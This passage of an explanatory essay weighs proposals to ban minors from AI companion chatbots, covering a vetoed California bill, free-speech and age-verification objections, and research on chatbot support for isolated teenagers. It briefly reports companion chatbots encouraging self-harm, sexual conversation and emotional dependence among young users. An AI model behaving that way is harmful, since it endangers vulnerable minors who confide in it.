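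Others want to keep minors away from AI companions altogether. Common Sense Media (2025) backed what it called first-in-the-nation legislation to ban them for minors. A California bill it sponsored would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversations, among other things. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, on the day he signed the milder law. He supported the bill's aim but feared that such broad restrictions might end up banning minors from using these products.

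### The case against a ban

One objection to a ban concerns free speech. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because children have First Amendment rights too. In 2025, however, it upheld a Texas law that requires pornography websites to check their visitors' ages. A ban on AI companions falls between these two cases because it would cover both sexual role-play, which states can restrict for minors, and ordinary conversation, such as a lonely girl talking about her day.

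Age checks also affect adults and older teenagers who would be allowed in. Someone who has to upload a passport before discussing depression gives up much of the anonymity that made it easy to talk. The company, or a contractor that checks ages for it, would then hold a record of who the person is, so a leak could do more damage.

The other objection is that a ban could cut off young people who have no one else to confide in. Those whose caregivers turned them away might not find a better listener if they lost access to chatbots. Chatbots are also cheap and have no waiting list. The survey researcher interviewed by Powell (2026), in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, thinks chatbots may help make up for the shortage of clinicians if their advice is sound.

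This objection is serious, but chatbots may be least helpful to the people it is meant to protect. In the study of vocational college students, those with little support from people in their lives gained less from a chatbot's support than those with more, and their social anxiety was more of a problem. If the same is true of teenagers, a chatbot is a poor substitute for people where it is most needed, though it could still be better than nothing.

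The effect of a ban also depends on what it covers. A teenager could still ask ChatGPT what to do about a violent father if the ban applied only to invented characters that act like a friend or partner. But a ban on every chatbot that can hold a personal conversation might leave the teenager with nowhere to ask without an adult finding out. Character.AI's decision to stop open-ended chats for under-18s was closer to a narrow ban, since general-purpose chatbots remained available.

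Better rules for how chatbots treat minors could prevent some of the harm without barring anyone from using them. An added instruction like the one Mock and colleagues tested could make chatbots less likely to encourage emotional dependence, though not much better at handling suicide risk or self-harm. Hanae Noirbent, one of JED's youth advisers, called for guardrails at the foundation's briefing in Congress in July 2026, but she also saw an opportunity for AI to direct young people to help such as the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which Americans can call or text at any hour.
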